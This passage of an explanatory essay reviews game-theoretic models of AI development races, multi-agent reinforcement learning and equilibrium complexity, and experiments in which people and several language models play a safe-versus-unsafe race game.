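Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is 0.3 and holds at any lag when it is 1.2. Disclosure therefore matters in the middle range, where the rival's response is a firm's main deterrent. In that range, both firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organization that tests AI models.

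### Stopping for good

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had studied firms that advance at full speed until they stop and can never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, then in any subgame perfect equilibrium the frontier never passes the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from a firm's own further progress. A firm that reaches this point knows its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. The frontier also goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

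Delays in learning that a rival has stopped undermine this reasoning. In one example, the hazard is so high that both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other's choices. But if it takes more than 15 units of time on average for a firm to learn that its rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until a disaster occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh model distrust by letting each firm suspect that its rival might be a type that never stops racing. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, racing forever and stopping together immediately are both equilibria. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust increases.

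Here, faster news can make things worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational (odds of 0.09 to 1). With the same example parameters, both firms can stop together if news takes slightly more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it arrives faster, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does not include firms that race regardless of incentives, so its case for disclosure assumes that each firm trusts the other to respond to them.

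The two models also treat lasting risk differently. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that if risk persisted after the firms stopped, a uniformly higher hazard would prolong the race, because the firms would have less future profit to protect. In the September model the risk does persist, but the threshold eventually rises to the level of firms that wait, so they have a reason to wait unless they are already too far above it.

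### Two firms, a known hazard and free safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* both firms know the hazard. If they disagreed about it, the outcome would depend on the more optimistic firm's belief. A firm that believed the hazard was 0.3 would expect to gain by leaving the threshold, and would leave even if its rival was convinced the hazard was 0.8. For both firms to stay, each must believe that the hazard exceeds the lower cutoff, not just that AI is dangerous.

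The race also has no finish line, so a small lead brings a modest gain in profit rather than victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states that trade safety for performance. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads have a large effect on who wins. Raising α to 3 and β to 2 in Fudenberg and Koh's example has a similar effect. More of each firm's gain then comes at its rival's expense. The lower cutoff stays at 0.5 but the upper one rises from 1 to 1.5, so racing is an MPE again at a hazard of 1.2.

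Fudenberg and Koh's most consequential assumption may be that safety advances on its own, without using either firm's resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm chooses only once, so no state evolves and no firm can respond to a rival's progress, but the model covers any number of firms. When more firms share the industry's fixed resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives.

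When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. If a firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader needs no such commitment because the follower can see what the leader does.

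Combining the two approaches would make g depend on what the firms spend. At a hazard of 0.3 in the example, pacing becomes an MPE once g reaches 0.7, so firms that could otherwise only race could spend enough to make pacing possible. But the threshold protects both firms, so each would be tempted to leave the spending to the other. A leader ahead of the threshold could also pay to help it catch up, instead of pausing or racing on. Whether that would make the leader more cautious or let it keep racing depends on how much speed it had to give up to fund safety.

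## Whether algorithms, people and language models play these equilibria

Harris and Vickers, and later Fudenberg and Koh, derived their equilibria mathematically. Real rivals would have to reach one in some other way, perhaps by trial and error. Computer scientists study this possibility in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs play the same stochastic game many times and each learns to raise its own payoff.

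### Learning by trial and error

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed stochastic games, also called Markov games, as the setting for reinforcement learning with more than one learner. The usual theory covered a single learner in an environment that did not adapt. A learner ends up with a *policy*, typically a table or neural network that takes the current state and returns an action or a probability for each action. Such a policy is a Markov strategy, but two learned policies need not form an MPE.

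In *Q-learning*, a standard method for a single learner, the program estimates how much each action in each state will eventually pay. After every step it moves the estimate towards the payoff it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With a rival present, there may be no single best action, because the answer depends on what the rival does. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, replaced the best action with an equilibrium. Their learner keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) for each player i and each pair of actions, and updates it by the rule

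Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − η) · Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) + η · [uᵢ + δ · Nᵢ(s′)]

where uᵢ is the payoff just received and η, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. To get Nᵢ(s′), the program treats its current estimates for the next state as the payoffs of a one-shot game, finds a Nash equilibrium of that game and takes player i's payoff in it.

Suppose that the two laboratories are each one step from finishing, and that one currently estimates its value as 3 if both work, 5 if it works alone, 1 if only its rival works and 2 if both rest. The rival's estimates mirror these. Each laboratory does better by working whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both work, which is worth 3 to each. This month both work and neither finishes. The laboratory has paid 1 and is back in the same state, so the value of both working, calculated from this month's outcome, is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7.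 With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls from 3 to 2.87. Luckier months raise it again, and if the learning rate shrinks slowly enough, the estimate settles at about 3.55, the value that solves the Bellman equation.

Hu and Wellman proved that their method converges, but only under restrictions on the one-shot games that come up during learning. They tested it on two small grid games, both of which broke the restrictions. It always converged in the first game, which had a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed in the second, which had three. Two learners that pick different equilibria of the same one-shot game will each wrongly predict what the other will do.

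Nash-Q also requires each program to see its rival's payoffs and solve a game at every step. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) argues that most learning rules with convergence proofs need so much coordination and calculation that they are better seen as ways to compute an equilibrium than as descriptions of how self-interested players learn.

A more natural learner would ignore the rival's reasoning and treat the rival as part of the environment, but this environment keeps changing. As the rival learns, the payoffs to each action change, and so does the value of every state the game might reach later. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) gives this as the reason convergence results for repeated one-shot games do not carry over to Markov games. For two players with exactly opposed interests, it proposes that each player revise its estimates of the states'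 values more slowly than its behaviour, so that the game looks almost fixed while the players adapt to it.

Learning is easier in a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because all equilibria give a player the same value and the algorithm doesn't have to choose among them. That value is the most the player can guarantee whatever its rival does. Littman's *minimax-Q* uses it in place of Nᵢ(s′) and computes it quickly with linear programming, a standard optimization method. But a race between companies that face a shared danger is not zero-sum, since a disaster would hurt them both.

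Littman's experiment also shows that beating particular opponents is poor evidence of an equilibrium. He trained four players of a simplified soccer game, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. All four won more than 99% of their games against a random opponent, and one of the Q-learners won 76% against a hand-built opponent. Littman then froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q players still won 35% and 37.5% of their games, while the Q-learners won none. The Q-learners always made the same move in the same position, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. Testing for an equilibrium therefore requires searching for a strategy that does better against the learned one.

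### How hard the equilibria are to find

Computing an approximate MPE, which Deng and colleagues showed is hard, belongs to a class of problems called PPAD. These problems always have a solution, but finding one may take extremely long. In the standard example, the task is to start at the beginning of one path in a huge network of one-way paths and find another place where a path starts or ends. There must be one, since the first path has to stop somewhere, but it may be exponentially many steps away.

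Deng and colleagues show that finding an MPE is a PPAD problem. They use a function that takes the players' strategies and, in each state, shifts probability towards actions that would give higher payoffs. The MPEs are exactly the strategies that this function leaves unchanged. Finding one is also at least as hard as any other problem in PPAD, because a stochastic game with one state and no future is an ordinary one-shot game, for which finding a Nash equilibrium is already that hard. In this sense, adding states and a future makes the problem no harder, which Deng and colleagues take as encouragement for people who design learning algorithms.

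In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) studied a weaker concept, *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a joint plan at random and no player would gain by opting out before seeing its part. Simple learning rules find such equilibria quickly in one-shot games, but in stochastic games it is PPAD-hard to find even an approximate one in which play depends only on the current state. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) confirms that Nash equilibria of this state-dependent kind are hard to find even when two players take turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the coarse correlated kind remains hard to find when only one of two players can influence the next state.

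Learners can find a coarse correlated equilibrium in a reasonable time if the mediator's plan may depend on the date as well as the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits Daskalakis and colleagues with an algorithm for this whose running time and data requirements grow only polynomially with the size of the game.

These results make it very unlikely that any method finds an MPE quickly in every game. They also weaken MPE as a prediction, because players can't be expected to reach an equilibrium that no fast procedure can find. But many games have a structure that makes an equilibrium easier to find. Abbring, Campbell and Yang (2026), in *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly*, computed an equilibrium of a detailed two-firm market in 10.2 seconds on one processor core. When both firms are indifferent between staying and leaving, staying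 must be worth exactly zero to each, so they could determine the value of those states without knowing what happens next. They also assumed that a better firm never leaves while a worse one stays, which rules out the competing equilibria.

For industries with more firms, the number of states is often a bigger obstacle than theoretical hardness, because it grows exponentially with the number of firms. As Abbring and colleagues recount, Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire developed a learning algorithm for this problem in 2001. It simulates the industry and, much like Q-learning, updates its estimates only for the states it visits. This saves a lot of computation but gives little information about states that the firms would rarely reach, and an MPE has to hold in those states too.

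### Predatory pricing

*Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) studies predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts prices to drive out rivals and raises them afterwards. Its model has three firms and four periods. A firm that charges less than average gradually gains customers, and a firm leaves for good once its demand falls too low to cover its costs. Each firm had its own neural network, which learned by playing against the others. Over 1,200 training runs, two firms always had a unit cost of 0.8, while the third's ranged from 0.42 to 0.95.

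Firms with a moderate cost advantage learned predatory pricing. In one example, the advantaged firm had a cost of 0.51 and priced close to it until one rival dropped out in the third period. The two remaining firms then raised their prices. With a larger advantage, the firm drove out both rivals. When costs were similar, all three firms stayed in the market.

Pieroth and colleagues then tested the result much as Littman had. They held two firms' strategies fixed and used a brute-force search on a fine grid to look for the third firm's most profitable alternative. No firm could have gained more than 0.032 by switching. The low-cost firm's possible gain was at most about 5% of the best profit available to it. Some of the weaker firms could have increased their profit by a much larger percentage, but they were earning almost nothing.

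The learned strategies are therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily an MPE. The search compared total profits from the start of the game and did not test whether each firm would behave optimally in states that were never reached. For example, a firm might have learned to keep prices ruinously low if its rival refused to leave, even though raising them would be more profitable at that point. The computation needed for the search also grows exponentially with the number of periods, which is why the game had only four.

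The same gap would matter in a simulated AI race. Two programs that learned to keep to Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold could pass such a test without learning a sensible response to a rival far above that threshold. Establishing an MPE would require starting the search from those states too.

### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play as companies in a technological race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the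 rival did.

Choosing Unsafe endangered only the player's own earnings, and only if that player won or tied. A player who had always chosen Unsafe then faced the maximum risk of losing all their earnings from the race, set at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. Losers kept what they had earned along the way, so a follower who chose Unsafe and still lost faced no penalty for it. In Harris and Vickers's race, a follower pays for effort whether they win or lose.

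The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their risk tolerance, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

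They had also worked out which of four simple strategies would form an equilibrium. At a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, players in equilibrium start with Unsafe and then either stick to it or copy the rival's last move. At 90% they start with Safe and then copy the rival, so two such players never choose Unsafe. The participants showed no sign of this switch to Safe at 90%. However, copying the rival is not a Markov strategy in this game, and an equilibrium among four strategies need not be an equilibrium of the full race, so this comparison doesn't test MPE directly.

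Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. This would fit the pacing equilibrium, in which the leader slows down while its follower races, but the statistical support is weak. In the two full regressions, the estimate for position was significant in the one that accounted for the participant's first move (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only after rounds in which both players chose Safe. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the same regressions imply a small effect in the opposite direction. Simpler regressions that estimate a single effect for all rounds also imply a small opposite effect. The effect of position is hard to estimate partly because choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so people inclined to take risks tend to become leaders. Even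 so, the paper's title claims more than these results can support.

The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. When a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe than if the rival had also chosen Safe. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

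This may not be the kind of response to history that MPE excludes, because the regressions included only part of the state. The gap between two players depends on how many more Unsafe choices one has made than the other, not on their total. Two players can be level after six rounds because both always chose Safe or because both always chose Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, winning rather than losing would be worth 100 points to a player in the first pair but only about 33 to a player in the second, who would probably lose everything after winning. Participants could see the accumulated risks on their screens. A rival who has just chosen Unsafe has probably done so before, so the rival's last move may partly serve as a proxy for those risks.

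But accumulated risk does not explain this result well. It makes winning less attractive, so it should have made participants more cautious, yet they responded to Unsafe with more Unsafe. A likelier explanation is that they did not know what kind of rival they faced and used its last move to predict its next one. In that case, Maskin and Tirole's answer to Rubinstein would apply, and the state should include beliefs about the rival. Participants may instead have simply been retaliating, which would not be Markov play under any definition of the state. A regression that controls for the round number and each player's total of Unsafe choices would show whether the last move has any effect beyond accumulated risk. Distinguishing learning from retaliation would also require asking participants what they expected their rival to do.

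### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared them with the human participants. For each population, they trained a statistical model to predict the next choice from five facts and measured how heavily it relied on each. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds and the weight of three of these facts. The other two, the player's own last move and the round number, account for the remaining weight.

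| Population | Unsafe choices | Rival's last move | Gap | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% | 22% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% | 12% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% | 17% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% | 40% |

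GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern and were hard to predict from any of the five facts. Claude Sonnet 5's choices depended on the rival's last move much as people's did, but it chose Unsafe less than half as often. People also varied far more among themselves. Pham and colleagues grouped similar records of play into eleven typical patterns, with about 13% of the records fitting none of them. Humans appeared in every pattern, while the two Claude models fell almost entirely into two.

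Some of the weights are misleading. GPT-5-nano seems to respond to the gap, as a Markov player in a race should, but it chose Unsafe so rarely that the statistical model could not predict when it would. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Both copies did the same, so the rival's last move only indicated which risk applied.

Claude Opus 5's behaviour would be consistent with a Markov strategy that depends only on the maximum risk. But at a maximum risk of 90%, two players who choose Safe unconditionally are not in equilibrium. In a nine-round race, they would tie and get 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe just once would win by half a step with only a 10% risk of losing everything, and could expect about 99 points. The expected gain from deviating would be different if Claude Opus 5 would respond to an Unsafe move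 by choosing Unsafe itself. As with the predatory firms, whether the two copies are in equilibrium therefore depends on what they would do in states they never reached, because both always chose Safe.

A Markov strategy also requires a player to know the current state. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but reconstructed the current state of the race only 37% of the time and updated it correctly after a move 22% of the time. A model can therefore recite the rules and return valid moves without following the game. This model was not one of the seven in the comparison, so its errors don't show that those models lost track too.

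The wording of the prompt also affected how often the model chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same selection effect as among people, in which players who often choose Unsafe become leaders by doing so.

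Pham and colleagues tested five of their seven models with a full range of such descriptions. In those five, moving from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The rate changed most in GPT-5.4-nano, where it had differed by only one point between a maximum risk of 10% and one of 90% in the two-player race. The description doesn't change the race or its payoffs. Unless it counts as giving the model different aims, it is not part of the state, and play in an MPE of the race would not depend on it.
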